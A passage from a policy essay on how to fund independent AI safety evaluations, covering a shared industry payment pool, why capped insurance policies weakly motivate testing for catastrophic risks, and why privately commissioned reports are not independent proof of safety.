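Companies that contribute to the pool would bear part of any waste, so they should be able to send the pool evidence that an evaluator overbilled. But they should not be able to stop the payment, or they could use a dispute over costs to punish an evaluator who criticized them. If the pool paid a flat fee, as the Gujarat researchers did, it would need to re-check some of the work to catch evaluators who did too little.

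Brundage and colleagues see promise in insurers, which lose money if they underestimate a risk. This incentive works best for ordinary accidents. Insurers have the least reason to investigate the largest dangers fully, because the harm can far exceed what a policy pays. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, the insurer's policy pays at most $200 million, and a $5 million test would halve that chance. The test would reduce the expected harm by $50 million but save the insurer only $1 million, so the insurer would not pay for it.

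AI companies could still pay for private evaluations. A company that privately hires an expert to find weaknesses wants an accurate answer, as MORSECORP presumably did, and can judge whether the work was worth the money. But the company should not be able to offer that expert's report to the public as independent proof of safety. For that, it should need a second report from an evaluator it did not choose.
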